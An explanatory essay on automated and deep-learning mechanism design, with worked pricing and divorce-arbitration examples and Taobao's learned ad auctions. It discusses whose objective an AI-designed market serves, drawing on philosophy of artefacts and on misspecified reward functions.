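# Automated and learned mechanism design, and whose objective an AI-designed market serves

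## How a computer designs a market, and what it means to own the objective

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that starts from a result somebody wants and looks for rules that would bring it about, although the designer does not know what the participants privately want. Most economic theory instead takes the rules of a market as given and works out how people will behave under them. Mechanism design applies to auctions, voting systems, tax schedules and divorce settlements. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for laying its foundations.

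For decades theorists designed such rules by hand, guessing that a certain auction would do well and then trying to prove it. This yielded only a handful of general-purpose designs. In automated mechanism design, somebody writes down an objective and a program searches the possible rules for those that do best on it. The survey *Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues, 2025) sorts two decades of this work into an older strand that uses linear programming, a second that learns from samples of past bids, and a recent one that uses deep learning. Deep learning relies on neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that training changes little by little to improve a score. Some projects add reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025)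 reviews its use for auctions and taxes, and *The AI Economist* applies it to a tax planner facing a simulated population. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025) uses a language model to design the mechanisms.

Few real markets run on such rules so far. Curry and colleagues mention that Yahoo gained millions of dollars in revenue by optimising a single parameter of its advertising auctions, but they know of no important market that uses the fully general methods. Theorists have also used these methods to find candidate rules to study. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) started from rules that a deep-learning algorithm had found in small cases, extended the pattern to any number of items, and proved the extended rule optimal by ordinary mathematics.

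A market's rules are supposed to serve somebody's purpose, however they are made, but people differ about whose. It may be the purpose of the principal, the person or body on whose behalf the market exists. It may be whatever the optimisation process in fact selected for. Or it may belong, by right, to the people who have to live under the rules. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* raises a difficulty for the last view, namely that people disagree, so it is unclear whose preferences a system should align with. Weighing these answers requires some idea of the inputs and outputs of the designer system, the program that selects the rules.

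### Rules that nobody gains by gaming

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into an outcome and payments. A sealed-bid auction, for example, uses bids to determine a winner and a price. Participants have private information that the principal lacks, which theorists call their type. In an auction, a bidder's type is what the item is worth to them. If participants can gain by misstating their type, some will, and the rule will then pick an outcome based on false information.

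Incentive compatibility means that no participant gains by misreporting their preferences. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, a bidder who values the item at 100 would gain nothing by winning with a bid of 100, so they bid less. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, so bidding 100 is the best they can do whatever the others bid.

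That second auction meets the strict version of the property, called implementation in dominant strategies, in which reporting truthfully is best no matter what anyone else reports. A weaker version, Bayes-Nash implementation, requires only that truthful reporting be best on average for a participant who does not know the others' types and assumes they report honestly. The strict version holds even when other people make mistakes or have wrong beliefs, but the weaker one leaves more rules to choose from and so can reach a better result.

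Individual rationality means that no participant is worse off for taking part. It also has stronger and weaker versions: a rule may guarantee that nobody regrets joining once all the types are known, or only that joining looks worthwhile on average to someone who knows their own type. Sandholm (2003), in *Automated Mechanism Design*, an early overview of the field, points out that without any such constraint, a designer who wants money could charge everyone an infinite amount.

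Under the revelation principle, a system that designs mechanisms can confine its search to truthful ones, because a truthful mechanism can reach any result that a gamed one can. The proof starts with any mechanism, including one in which the participants' best strategy is to lie, and puts a layer of software in front of it. Participants tell the software their true types, and the software works out the lie that each of them would have told and submits it on their behalf. The outcome is the same as before, and nobody has a reason to deceive the software, because it already plays their best strategy for them. The argument assumes unlimited computing power. Sandholm notes settings where it fails because the best truthful mechanism is too hard to run, and a mechanism that invites insincere reports serves the designer strictly better when the participants cannot do the hard computation either.

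### The 2002 formulation

There is a well-known obstacle to finding truthful rules in general. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible outcomes, and no limit on what people may prefer, every rule that does not simply make one participant a dictator will sometimes reward a lie. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, observed that the theorem concerns rules that must work for all preferences whatever. A rule built for one particular setting need only work for the preferences that can occur there. They proposed to have a computer build such a rule afresh each time, from these inputs:

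- a set of possible outcomes;
- for each participant, a list of possible types and the prior probability of each;
- for each participant, a utility function, which gives the worth of every outcome to every type;
- an objective function g, which assigns a number to each combination of types and outcome.

The output is a table that gives an outcome for every combination of reports. The table must be incentive compatible, in whichever of the two versions the user picks, and must maximize the expected value of g among all tables that meet that condition. A common choice for g is the simplest form of social welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities, but g can be any function that a computer can evaluate quickly.

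How hard the search is depends on whether the rule may use chance. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-complete for deterministic rules without payments. This means a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that any exists. The result holds under either version of incentive compatibility, even when there are only two participants and the objective is simply social welfare. The proofs translate a classic hard puzzle into a mechanism design problem, so a fast way of designing mechanisms would also be a fast way of solving the puzzle. For the Bayes-Nash case, the puzzle is to pack a knapsack to a target value within a weight limit.

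Lotteries remove the difficulty. The table then holds probabilities, giving the chance of each outcome for every combination of reports. A participant's expected utility and the expected objective are both weighted sums of these probabilities, and "truth is at least as good as this lie" becomes a linear inequality. Maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities is linear programming, which standard software solves in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the input. Two participants with ten types each and five possible outcomes give 500 unknown probabilities. The strict version of incentive compatibility adds about 2,000 inequalities and the weak version about 200. The method is practical only for a few participants, because the table grows exponentially with their number.

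Lotteries can also improve the result, as Conitzer and Sandholm show in a small example. Participant one is equally likely to be type A, who values three outcomes at 1, 2 and 0, or type B, who values them at 8, 2 and 0. Participant two values only the third outcome, at 4. Ideally, the rule would choose the first outcome for type B and the third for type A, for an average welfare of 6. But type A would then get 0 by being honest and 1 by posing as B. The best deterministic rule gives A the second outcome instead, which lowers average welfare to 5. A coin toss between the second and third outcomes gives A an expected value of 1, as much as A would get by lying, and raises average welfare to 5.5.

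The 2002 version has no payments and no participation constraint. Sandholm's overview adds both, so the method can also design auctions and pricing. With payments allowed, a deterministic rule that maximises welfare is easy to find, because the known Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others, already maximises it. Finding a deterministic rule that maximises revenue is still NP-complete. Even so, Sandholm reports that in early tests the system rediscovered Myerson's revenue-maximising auction for a single item, and that off-the-shelf software could usually handle tens of types and tens of outcomes in under a minute.

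### One buyer, two prices

The smallest pricing problem shows all the parts at work. A seller has one item, which is worth nothing to the seller. A single buyer values it at 1 or at 3, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. Let x₁ be the probability that a buyer who reports 1 receives the item and t₁ the payment, and let x₃ and t₃ be the same for a buyer who reports 3. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Incentive compatibility requires that

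- a buyer with value 3 does not gain by reporting 1: 3x₃ − t₃ ≥ 3x₁ − t₁;
- a buyer with value 1 does not gain by reporting 3: x₁ − t₁ ≥ x₃ − t₃.

Individual rationality requires that

- a buyer with value 3 does not lose by taking part: 3x₃ − t₃ ≥ 0;
- a buyer with value 1 does not lose by taking part: x₁ − t₁ ≥ 0.

The last constraint caps the low-value buyer's payment, t₁, at x₁. The first constraint then caps the high-value buyer's payment, t₃, at 3x₃ − 2x₁. The term 2x₁ is the discount that gets a high-value buyer to report truthfully, and it grows with x₁ because posing as a low-value buyer is more tempting when low-value buyers get the item more often. With payments at their caps, the other two constraints hold as long as x₃ is at least x₁. Expected revenue is the average of the two payments, (3x₃ − x₁)/2. Expected welfare adds the buyer's gain to the seller's, so the payments cancel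 and leave (3x₃ + x₁)/2.

Both expressions rise with x₃, so a buyer with value 3 should always get the item. The best x₁ depends on the objective. Revenue is highest when a buyer with value 1 never gets the item, equivalent to a posted price of 3, while welfare is highest when that buyer always gets it, equivalent to a posted price of 1.

| | Price 1 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys | Either type | Only a buyer with value 3 |
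| Expected revenue | 1 | 1.5 |
| Expected gain to the buyer | 1 | 0 |
| Expected welfare | 2 | 1.5 |

If the objective puts weight w on revenue and 1 − w on welfare, it becomes (3x₃ + (1 − 2w)x₁)/2. When w is below 0.5, the coefficient of x₁ is positive and the best rule sets x₁ to 1. When w is above 0.5, the coefficient is negative and the best rule sets x₁ to 0. In terms of prices, the objective equals 2 − w at a price of 1 and 1.5 at a price of 3, so the best price jumps from 1 to 3 as w passes 0.5. The buyer, the constraints and the solver stay the same, so changing the weight is enough to change who gets the item and who keeps the gain.

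For some values of w, the objective does not determine a single price. When w is exactly 0.5, the two prices tie. When w is 0, the payment drops out of the objective, and every price up to 1 gives the same welfare of 2. The solver still returns one of the tied prices, but which one depends on the internals of the software, because nobody stated a preference among them.

### What people supply besides the objective

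The price depends on the seller's prior beliefs about buyers as well as on the objective, so whoever supplies the prior also influences the price. Suppose the seller cares only about revenue and the probability of a high-value buyer is q. A price of 3 earns 3q on average and a price of 1 earns 1, so the higher price is better only when q exceeds one third. A seller who believes that a quarter of buyers are high-value will charge 1, even if the objective and the solver stay the same.

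Economists have long been uneasy about designing around a prior. The Wilson doctrine holds that a mechanism should not depend on the prior, because the designer often does not know it. Sandholm replies that a large company buying from its established suppliers knows a good deal about their costs and would be silly to ignore it, and that revenue-maximising auctions need a prior in any case. The second reply is persuasive, because the best price in the example switches with q. But it does not explain where to get a trustworthy prior, and writing one down in full can be impossible. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2016), in *Sample Complexity of Automated Mechanism Design*, count the probabilities needed when bidders value bundles of items independently of one another. With two bidders, five items and ten possible values per bundle, their formula gives 2 × 10³². With the more scalable methods,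 people supply samples of bidders' valuations instead.

People also choose the constraints, and changing these can alter the rules as much as changing the objective. Sandholm's best-known example is a divorcing couple with one painting. An arbitrator may give it to the husband, give it to the wife, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse is independently attached to the painting with probability 0.2 and fairly indifferent with probability 0.8. An attached spouse values having it at 100 and joint ownership at 50, while an indifferent one values them at 2 and 1. Both types value the other spouse getting it at 0 and burning it at −10. The objective is the sum of the two utilities, and payments are not possible.

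Under the strict version of incentive compatibility, the optimal deterministic rule gives the painting to the husband whatever anyone reports. Always giving it to the wife would have done equally well. Sandholm remarks that the solver does not optimize for fairness, because fairness was not part of the objective. The arbitrator's objective stays the same throughout, but the rule changes completely under the weaker version. If only one spouse claims to be attached, that spouse gets the painting; if neither does, it goes to the museum; if both do, the arbitrator burns it. The threat of burning keeps indifferent spouses from exaggerating, and on the utilities just given, this rule raises expected welfare from 21.6 to about 32.5. If the rule may also use lotteries, the arbitrator burns the painting with 45 per cent probability when both claim attachment, and expected welfare reaches about 35.

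Many systems search only one class of mechanisms, the affine maximisers, a family of auctions that generalises Vickrey-Clarke-Groves by giving some bidders extra weight and some outcomes a bonus. Every auction in the family is truthful, which makes it safe to search. Curry and colleagues warn that restricting the search this way may rule out the true optimum in realistic problems. A narrower class needs less data. The number of samples that Balcan and colleagues require for the whole family grows exponentially with the number of items, but their bound for a small subfamily, which allows a bonus only when one bidder takes everything, does not depend on the number of items or bidders. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012), which also searched a restricted space, suggested using its method to tune a mechanism that theorists had already produced.

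Choosing a class of permitted rules can also involve a value judgement. Balcan and colleagues exclude auctions that use lotteries, partly because bidders may find the results unfair after the fact and partly because such auctions are harder to understand. Both reasons concern what people will accept, and a reader who inspects only the objective would miss them because they affect which rules are permitted.

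### Four senses of owning an objective

Asking whose objective a market serves raises at least four questions, which can have different answers: who chose the objective, who benefits from it, who can change it, and who has to answer for its effects. In the pricing problem, suppose a theatre sells its tickets through a platform. An engineer at the platform sets w to 1, the theatre receives the revenue, and the platform's managers can change w at any time. When the public complains that cheap seats have vanished, the theatre's board has to explain itself.

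The engineer owns the objective in the sense that they stated it. This sense of ownership is the easiest to check, because a formula in a program has an author and usually a date.

The theatre owns the objective in the sense of benefiting from it. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) formalise this sense in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions*. They call a designer benevolent if the objective is something like the sum of the participants' utilities or the utility of the worst-off participant. A self-interested designer has an objective of the form g(o) + Σπᵢ, where g(o) is the designer's own liking for the outcome and Σπᵢ is the total that participants pay. Participants' preferences matter only through the constraints, because people who would lose by taking part stay away. They note that even a self-interested designer will therefore leave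 participants reasonably well off, though not necessarily with the outcome that maximises welfare. They regard self-interest as the normal case in electronic commerce. A benevolent designer can also write an objective that benefits only others, as the arbitrator in the divorce case does by stating one made up entirely of two other people's utilities.

The platform's managers own the objective in the sense that they can change it, sometimes even after announcing the rules. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes Akbarpour and Li's result on credible mechanisms, in which the organiser gains nothing by breaking the rules in ways participants cannot detect. They proved that an optimal auction cannot be credible if it is also strategy-proof and takes sealed bids in a single round. In a second-price auction, for example, an auctioneer who alone sees the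 bids can break the agreed rule by inventing a bid just below the highest and keeping the extra payment.

Finally, the theatre's board owns the objective in the sense of answering for it. There is little about this kind of ownership in the formal literature. Sandholm counts shifting the burden of design from people to a machine as an advantage of automation, but by burden he means labour. When a linear program finds the price, complaints about it still go to a person or an institution.

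Owning the objective, as meant here, is separate from owning intellectual property. A firm may hold the copyright in the pricing software, or keep its formula as a trade secret, without having chosen the objective in a given market or gaining anything from it.

### Intended objective, stated objective and score

The word "objective" also has three meanings here. The intended objective is what the principal wants the market to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The stated objective is the formula or text somebody gives the designer system to express that goal. The score is the number the system computes and improves during the search.

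A stated objective can differ from what the designer wants before any computer is involved. An arbitrator who wants a decent settlement but writes down the sum of two utilities has left out fairness, and possibly an objection to burning paintings. Sandholm's overview also describes a case in which the designers brought the stated objective closer to the intended one. A community must decide whether to build a bridge. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves makes the right decision, but it collects payments from the voters that must then be wasted, because returning the money would disturb the incentives. An objective that counts only the merits of the decision ignores this waste. Sandholm and his colleagues counted it as a loss and ran the search again. The new mechanisms never wasted any money, and under the weaker version of incentive compatibility the community built the bridge exactly when that was best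 for its members. A classic theorem rules out a general mechanism with these properties, but it doesn't rule out the computed one, which had to work only in this particular setting.

In the pricing example, the score equals the stated objective because the program is given the true probabilities and computes expected revenue exactly. The two can differ when the program has to work from data. Suppose the seller knows only the values of ten past buyers, and the program maximises average revenue over those ten. A price of 3 then scores higher than a price of 1 only if at least four of the ten were high-value buyers. If high and low values are equally likely, a sample of ten contains three or fewer high-value buyers about 17 per cent of the time. In those cases the program correctly maximises its score and returns a price of 1, although a price of 3 would maximise expected revenue, the stated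 objective. Balcan and colleagues show how many samples are enough to make the difference between score and stated objective small, with high probability, for every auction in the class at once.

More data will not close every gap between what a principal asks for and what a system optimizes. Neural auction design, as Novikov describes it, replaces the exact truthfulness constraint with a penalty for regret, the most a bidder could gain by bidding untruthfully. Training therefore maximizes revenue minus a penalty for estimated regret, while the principal asked for the highest revenue among auctions with zero regret.

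## The view that the objective stays with whoever set it

The simplest answer is that a market's objective belongs to the principal, even when a computer does the design work. The objective is an input to the search. A faster solver or a larger neural network may find better rules, but the principal has already decided what counts as better.

The mathematics directly supports this view. Conitzer and Sandholm write out the linear program for a purely self-interested designer. Nearly all of it is constraints for truthfulness and participation. The designer's objective is a single expression at the end, which the solver maximises. Replacing that expression with the sum of the participants' utilities would turn a selfish design problem into a benevolent one without changing any other line.

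In *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman replace one objective with another in this way. Two people must choose between two options and disagree. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder gets their choice but pays the other a fraction h of the winning bid plus a fraction k of the losing bid. A search routine tries values of h and k, computes how people would bid, scores the result and repeats. The researchers first asked for the smallest gap between the average utility of winners and that of losers, and the search returned h = 0 and k = 1. They then asked for the smallest average gap in utility between the two people in a pair. From the same starting point, the same routine returned h = 0.49 and k = 1. The practical difference is modest. By their formula for how people bid, the first rule would leave an average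 gap of about 0.185 on the second objective, against 0.176 for the second rule.

The guarantee that Balcan and colleagues prove for auctions learned from samples also holds whether the program finds the exact optimum, an approximation, or a result by some unexplained procedure. The objective is still the seller's revenue, and a weaker search reduces that revenue by roughly the amount by which it falls short of the best result on the sample.

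### Makers and supervisors

Some philosophers defend a more general view, that what a made thing is for depends on what its maker meant it to do. Risto Hilpinen, in "Authors and Artifacts" (1993), holds that an artefact has an author whose intentions partly determine what it is. The author has a purpose and a description of an object that would serve it, and one can judge the result by how well the purpose, description and finished object fit together. Randall Dipert, in *Artifacts, Art Works, and Agency* (1993), distinguishes things that people merely use for an end from tools, which someone has altered to suit that end. He reserves the word "artefact" for tools whose makers also want others to recognise what the tools are for. Amie Thomasson, in "Artifacts and Human Concepts" (2007), argues that an object belongs to an artefact kind, such as chairs, only if its maker had a substantive idea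 of what such things are, intended to make one, and largely succeeded.

These theories are about made things in general, and applying them to the rules of a market extends them. Hilpinen's scheme carries over most easily. The purpose corresponds to the intended objective, the description to the stated objective, and the finished object to the mechanism. The scheme also supports the view that the objective stays with whoever set it. If an arbitrator forgets to mention fairness and then dislikes the settlement the solver returns, the arbitrator can call it bad only by comparing it with what they wanted, because nothing would have gone wrong if the purpose had passed to the solver.

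Unlike a chair, a designer system makes its own choices. Sven Nyholm, in "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018), discusses self-driving cars and military robots, which raise the same difficulty. He grants that they have a limited kind of agency, since they pursue goals in response to their surroundings and within certain rules. But people supervise them and can stop them or take over, and he sees this as a collaboration with a human in charge. To find the responsible person, he asks, among other things, who can start or stop the machine, whose preferences about how it operates it follows, and who can monitor it.

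Nyholm's own cases don't include markets, but if these questions are applied to one, the answer is whoever can switch the auction off, change its objective and read its results. Usually that is also the maker. When a platform buys its design software from a vendor, the vendor's intentions explain the software, but the platform supervises the auction and uses the software to make a particular set of rules. The platform therefore has the better claim to the objective on both accounts.

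### A selfish principal is still the principal

The view doesn't require the objective to be a good one. In Conitzer and Sandholm's formula, a self-interested designer's objective has two terms, g(o) for the outcome and Σπᵢ for payments. If g is zero everywhere, the designer wants only money. If payments are impossible, as in the barter exchanges they mention, g is the whole objective.

Participants can never make such a designer worse off by taking part, because the mechanism could always ignore them. The designer may still waste value. A revenue-maximising auction sometimes leaves the item unsold even though the seller has no use for it. In the earlier pricing problem, this happens half the time at a price of 3.

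Finding the best mechanism is the same kind of computational problem whether the designer is selfish or generous. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete for a designer who wants only money, and also for one who cares only about the outcome and cannot take payments. Both results hold even with a single participant whose types are all equally likely. The problem again becomes tractable if the mechanism can use lotteries.

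The g(o) term can also lead a selfish designer to the same price as one who maximises welfare. Suppose the seller is a theatre that cares only about itself but dislikes empty seats, so each sale is worth an extra g to it on top of the price. A price of 3 sells half the time and brings the theatre 1.5 + 0.5g on average. A price of 1 always sells and brings 1 + g. Once g exceeds 1, the theatre charges 1, which a designer who maximises welfare could also choose. The buyer cannot tell from the price which of the two set it. Finding out whose objective the market serves requires looking at the formula and at who wrote it.

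### Who sets the weights at Taobao

The best-documented deployed case is Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, which auctions advertising slots each time a user opens a page. The usual rule for such slots, the generalised second-price auction, ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept its place. *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ranking and the second-price idea but replaces the fixed formula with a neural network.

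They illustrate the possible gain with three ads and two slots. The ads bid 10, 2.4 and 1.3 per click, with click chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The usual rule shows the first two and earns 0.87 per page view. A hand-made curved formula shows the first and third instead, which raises revenue to 1.33 and expected clicks from 0.3 to 0.4. Some of that revenue comes from a shortcut in the payment calculation, and charging the exact minimum bid would bring in about 1.24.

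Deep GSP, as they call the full system, works in these steps:

- The network takes the bid and the features of the ad, the advertiser and the user, and produces a multiplier. The bid times the multiplier is the ad's rank score.
- The highest-scoring ads win the slots, and each winner pays approximately the lowest bid that would have held its position.
- Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise a weighted sum of performance measures, with a penalty wherever a higher bid would lower an ad's score.

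The weighted sum is the stated objective, and the network does not choose the weights. Zhang and colleagues treat them as inputs. They explain that a platform may stress clicks and revenue in ordinary periods, then lean towards purchases and sales volume during shopping festivals. They tested several settings on one per cent of Taobao's traffic on 1 August 2020. Some of the changes relative to the usual rule were:

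| Measures in the objective | Ad revenue | Click rate | Purchase rate | Sales volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +5.2% | +3.1% | +0.8% | −2.0% |
| Revenue and clicks | −0.3% | +12.8% | +20.0% | +7.5% |
| Revenue and sales volume | +0.2% | +3.3% | +3.6% | +38.7% |
| All five measures tested | +1.8% | +6.2% | +5.9% | +3.7% |

Revenue and sales volume are measured per thousand ad views, and the fifth measure is how often users add a product to their basket. The test was small and covered only one date, so it does not establish the exact percentages. Still, the pattern fits the view, because the results change with the weights while the method stays the same.

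Advertisers have no say over the weights and can lose heavily when the platform changes them. When Zhang and colleagues switched the objective from revenue to clicks in an offline simulation, advertisers kept only 64 per cent of their former utility. To protect advertisers, the researchers added a constraint that none should fall below a minimum share of their former utility, which the platform chooses. With the minimum set at 80 per cent, advertisers kept 82 per cent and the platform reached 84 per cent of what it could have achieved without the constraint.

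*Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a successor at Taobao, Deep Neural Auction (DNA), and again calls the weights "the inputs of our problem". One network summarises all the competing ads without their bids. A second turns each ad's features, its bid and that summary into a score that always rises with the bid. During training, a third component replaces sorting, whose output jumps as scores change, with a smooth approximation, so that the effect of a small change in the network can be traced through the whole auction. The live system uses exact sorting.

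Over two weeks in early 2021 and about one billion auctions, Liu and colleagues compared DNA with a widely used rule that ranks ads by a fixed weighted formula. They adjusted DNA's weights until it earned the same revenue as the rule. In separate runs, the click rate rose by 11.6 per cent, the purchase rate by 31.3 per cent and sales volume by 16.2 per cent. Because people chose whatever weights would keep revenue level, the intended objective was closer to improving results for shoppers and advertisers without losing revenue than to maximising any particular weighted sum.

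Taobao's staff supervise the system as Nyholm describes, though at some distance. The system can turn fresh records of user behaviour into a new live model within 20 minutes, and it handled nearly one million auctions a second at the peak of a shopping festival. Nobody can study each new version of the rules at that pace. Staff control the weights, the tests and a tool for returning to an earlier model. Liu and colleagues attribute the choice of weights to the platform's business strategy but do not say who in the company makes it.

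### What has come since

More recent designs generate the whole sequence of ads, because the chance of a click on one ad depends on the ads around it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising*, set out to improve on DNA this way. Taobao has about 50 candidate ads for about five slots, which allows some 254 million orderings, too many to check while a page loads. Their network therefore picks the ads one at a time. During training, it is guided by a second network that has been trained to predict clicks for a complete sequence. They report higher revenue and click rates than existing methods in offline and online tests. *NGA* (2025) proposes a generative auction that does not pick ads one at a time.

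Zhu and colleagues also changed the objective from DNA's weighted sum to the platform's revenue, subject to incentive compatibility and individual rationality. They set this objective when they stated the problem, so it remains a human choice. But the theory they build on, Myerson's, is about revenue, which makes revenue the convenient objective to choose. A method can therefore influence which objective people set. Zhang (2021), in *A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches*, notes that the influence also runs the other way, because platforms' objectives keep changing and this makes researchers more inclined to use systems that they can retrain as conditions change.

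Tencent, another Chinese technology company, kept the same measure of success while changing its method. *UniVA* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of a learned ad-ranking system on 20 per cent of the advertising traffic of WeChat Channels, a video service. Engineers compared the sales volume from four successive versions with that from the same production system. The first version increased sales volume by 0.22 per cent and the third by 1.03 per cent.

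A harder case for the view is a system in which a model picks the weights. *MetaStrategy* (Lai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Taobao's homepage feed, which recommends products and is not an auction. A language model reads a user's recent behaviour and writes a short file of settings, including how much weight to give engagement, purchases and commercial value for that user. Ordinary software checks the file and builds a list of items from it. A separate model, the Evaluator, then chooses whether to show the user that list or one from about ten existing methods. In a seven-day test, the Evaluator picked the language model's list 28 per cent of the time, and the total value of transactions rose by 2.8 per cent.

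The objective seems to have moved into the Evaluator, with the weights now part of the means. If the objective were just the weights, it would now belong to the language model. Lai and colleagues left the Evaluator unchanged and describe it as representing the "platform-side decision boundary", within which the language model searches. It combines predictions about clicks, purchases, scrolling and advertising income. A weighted sum is short enough for its author to read and defend, but the Evaluator is itself a network trained on data, so the platform owns it without being able to read the objective directly from it.

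### Rules that nobody foresaw

A principal may set an objective without knowing what rules the method will produce. *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*, which describes the first experiments with the method, reports that the program created new optimal mechanisms for settling divorces. An arbitrator who asked for the highest total utility might not expect a rule that sometimes burns the disputed painting. DNA's rules are even harder to understand, since each ad's score passes through a hundred linear functions and depends on all the other candidates. It may seem odd to say that such rules carry out the purpose of someone who could not have described them.

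But people often intend a thing under a description and leave the details open. A town that commissions a bridge to carry lorries intends the bridge it gets, even if no councillor can follow the stress calculations. Similarly, a seller can intend "the truthful auction with the highest expected revenue", whichever auction that turns out to be. This probably satisfies even Thomasson's demand for a substantive idea of the thing, because the objective and constraints specify much of what the seller wants.

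The principal can also check a learned mechanism without understanding how it works. Liu and colleagues compared the scores DNA gave ads with the performance measures it was supposed to raise, and found a correlation of 0.989 on test data. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a higher bid always raised an ad's score in Deep GSP, and found small regions where it did not, far from the bids advertisers actually made.

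Such checks cover only what someone thought to measure. The weighted sum in Deep GSP has no term for an advertiser's loss when the platform changes its priorities, so a principal who looked only at that sum would miss the loss. The reply therefore shows that the objective belongs to the principal, but not that the principal chose every effect of the rules. Whether anyone is to blame for effects that nobody could foresee (the "responsibility gap") is a separate question.

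### When a company disagrees with itself

This view assumes the principal has a single intention. But an advertising team may want revenue while a shopping team wants satisfied customers, and the weights in the formula may be a compromise that neither team would have chosen. It is then unclear whose intention it expresses.

Part of the reply is that organisations routinely make decisions no member would have made alone. A budget is the company's budget even if every department dislikes it, because the company has a procedure for adopting one. By the same reasoning, the stated objective belongs to the company if someone with the authority to settle the weights did so.

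The intended objective is more troublesome, because a compromise on weights may not produce a compromise on results. In the earlier pricing problem, suppose the advertising team wants a weight of 0.9 on revenue, the shopping team wants 0.2, and they settle on the average, 0.55. The best price jumps from 1 to 3 as the weight passes 0.5, so the solver charges 3, the same price it would have charged using the advertising team's weight. If the teams had started from 0.7 and 0.2, the average would have been 0.45 and the solver would have charged 1, the price the shopping team wanted.

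The teams can divide the gains by setting a constraint, but not by averaging their weights. If they agree to maximize welfare while keeping expected revenue at or above 1.25, halfway between its values at the two prices, the best rule gives the item to a low-value buyer half the time for an average payment of 0.5, and always gives it to a high-value buyer for 2. Expected welfare is then 1.75, also halfway between its values at the two prices.

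Taobao's engineers use something similar. *UGR* (2026) describes a test of a new ranking model for its homepage feed, on at least five per cent of traffic for more than 14 days. Sales volume rose by 2.1 per cent, and the model also had to satisfy "guardrail" limits on two advertising measures. One fell by 0.93 per cent, which was within its limit. A guardrail lets one part of a business pursue its own aim while limiting the harm to another part, and it records what each side has been promised.

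The view is less useful where nobody has the authority to settle the matter and each team adjusts the weights whenever it can. The formula still has an author at any given moment, but there may be no intended objective behind it by which to judge the rules.

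## The view that the working objective is whatever the optimisation selected for

The program that designs a market's rules returns the ones that score best, even when nobody at the company has settled what the market is for. The rival view holds that, in every market, one should find out what a rule is for by asking what the search selected it for. The search has no access to what the principal wants. It compares candidates by score and keeps the better ones, so the score explains why the winning rule exists.

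In the earlier example of the ten past buyers, the seller wanted the most revenue from future buyers, and a price of 3 would have brought in more than a price of 1. The program returned 1 because the sample was unlucky. The ten records, rather than the seller's wish, therefore explain why the price is 1 and not 3.

### Function as a history of selection

Hearts are for pumping blood, although nobody designed them. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, explains functions of this sort by a thing's history, not by what it can do now. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it meets either of two conditions:

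- it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did;
- it is the product of a device whose own function is to bring about F, and which normally does so by making things of this kind.

A heart meets the copying condition, because the hearts of its owner's ancestors pumped blood and so helped to spread the genes for hearts. Millikan calls a function derived when a thing gets it from the device that made it. She means the definition to cover artefacts, customs and words as well as organs.

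She accepts the odd consequence that if a cosmic accident produced an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood but would not have pumping as its function, because it has the wrong history. For markets, this means nobody can tell what a rule is for just by reading it. Two auctions with identical rules could have different functions if one came from a search for revenue and the other from a search for welfare.

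Millikan's theory fits evolutionary search especially well. Suppose a program tests a hundred auction rules on simulated bidders who cannot leave, copies the ten highest earners with small random changes, and repeats the process. Rules with a steep entry fee will earn more, so after enough rounds every surviving rule will probably have one. The principal wanted revenue from real bidders, who would walk away from such a fee. But the fee was copied because it took money from bidders who could not leave, so by the copying condition, its function is to take money from such bidders.

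Other methods fit less well. A linear program works out the best table directly, so the table does not descend from earlier versions. Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers, so each version is an altered copy of the last, but the versions do not multiply and compete as organisms do. It is more natural to say that the rules these methods produce have derived functions, which depend on what the designer system is for.

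### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The selection view matters mainly because people can't write down everything they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* by comparing contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's actions. A complete contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance, which no real contract does. For example, a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

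Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts carry over to reward functions, and from there to markets:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps | A market example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Unforeseen side effects | No term for advertisers who lose when the weights change |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | Engineering takes effort | A team ignores a rare type of bidder |
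| A court could not verify the fact | No known method can learn the quantity | Shoppers' long-term trust in the site |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward | New weights before a shopping festival |
| The parties expect a court to fill gaps | Designers expect a third party to fill gaps | A regulator rules on a practice later |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

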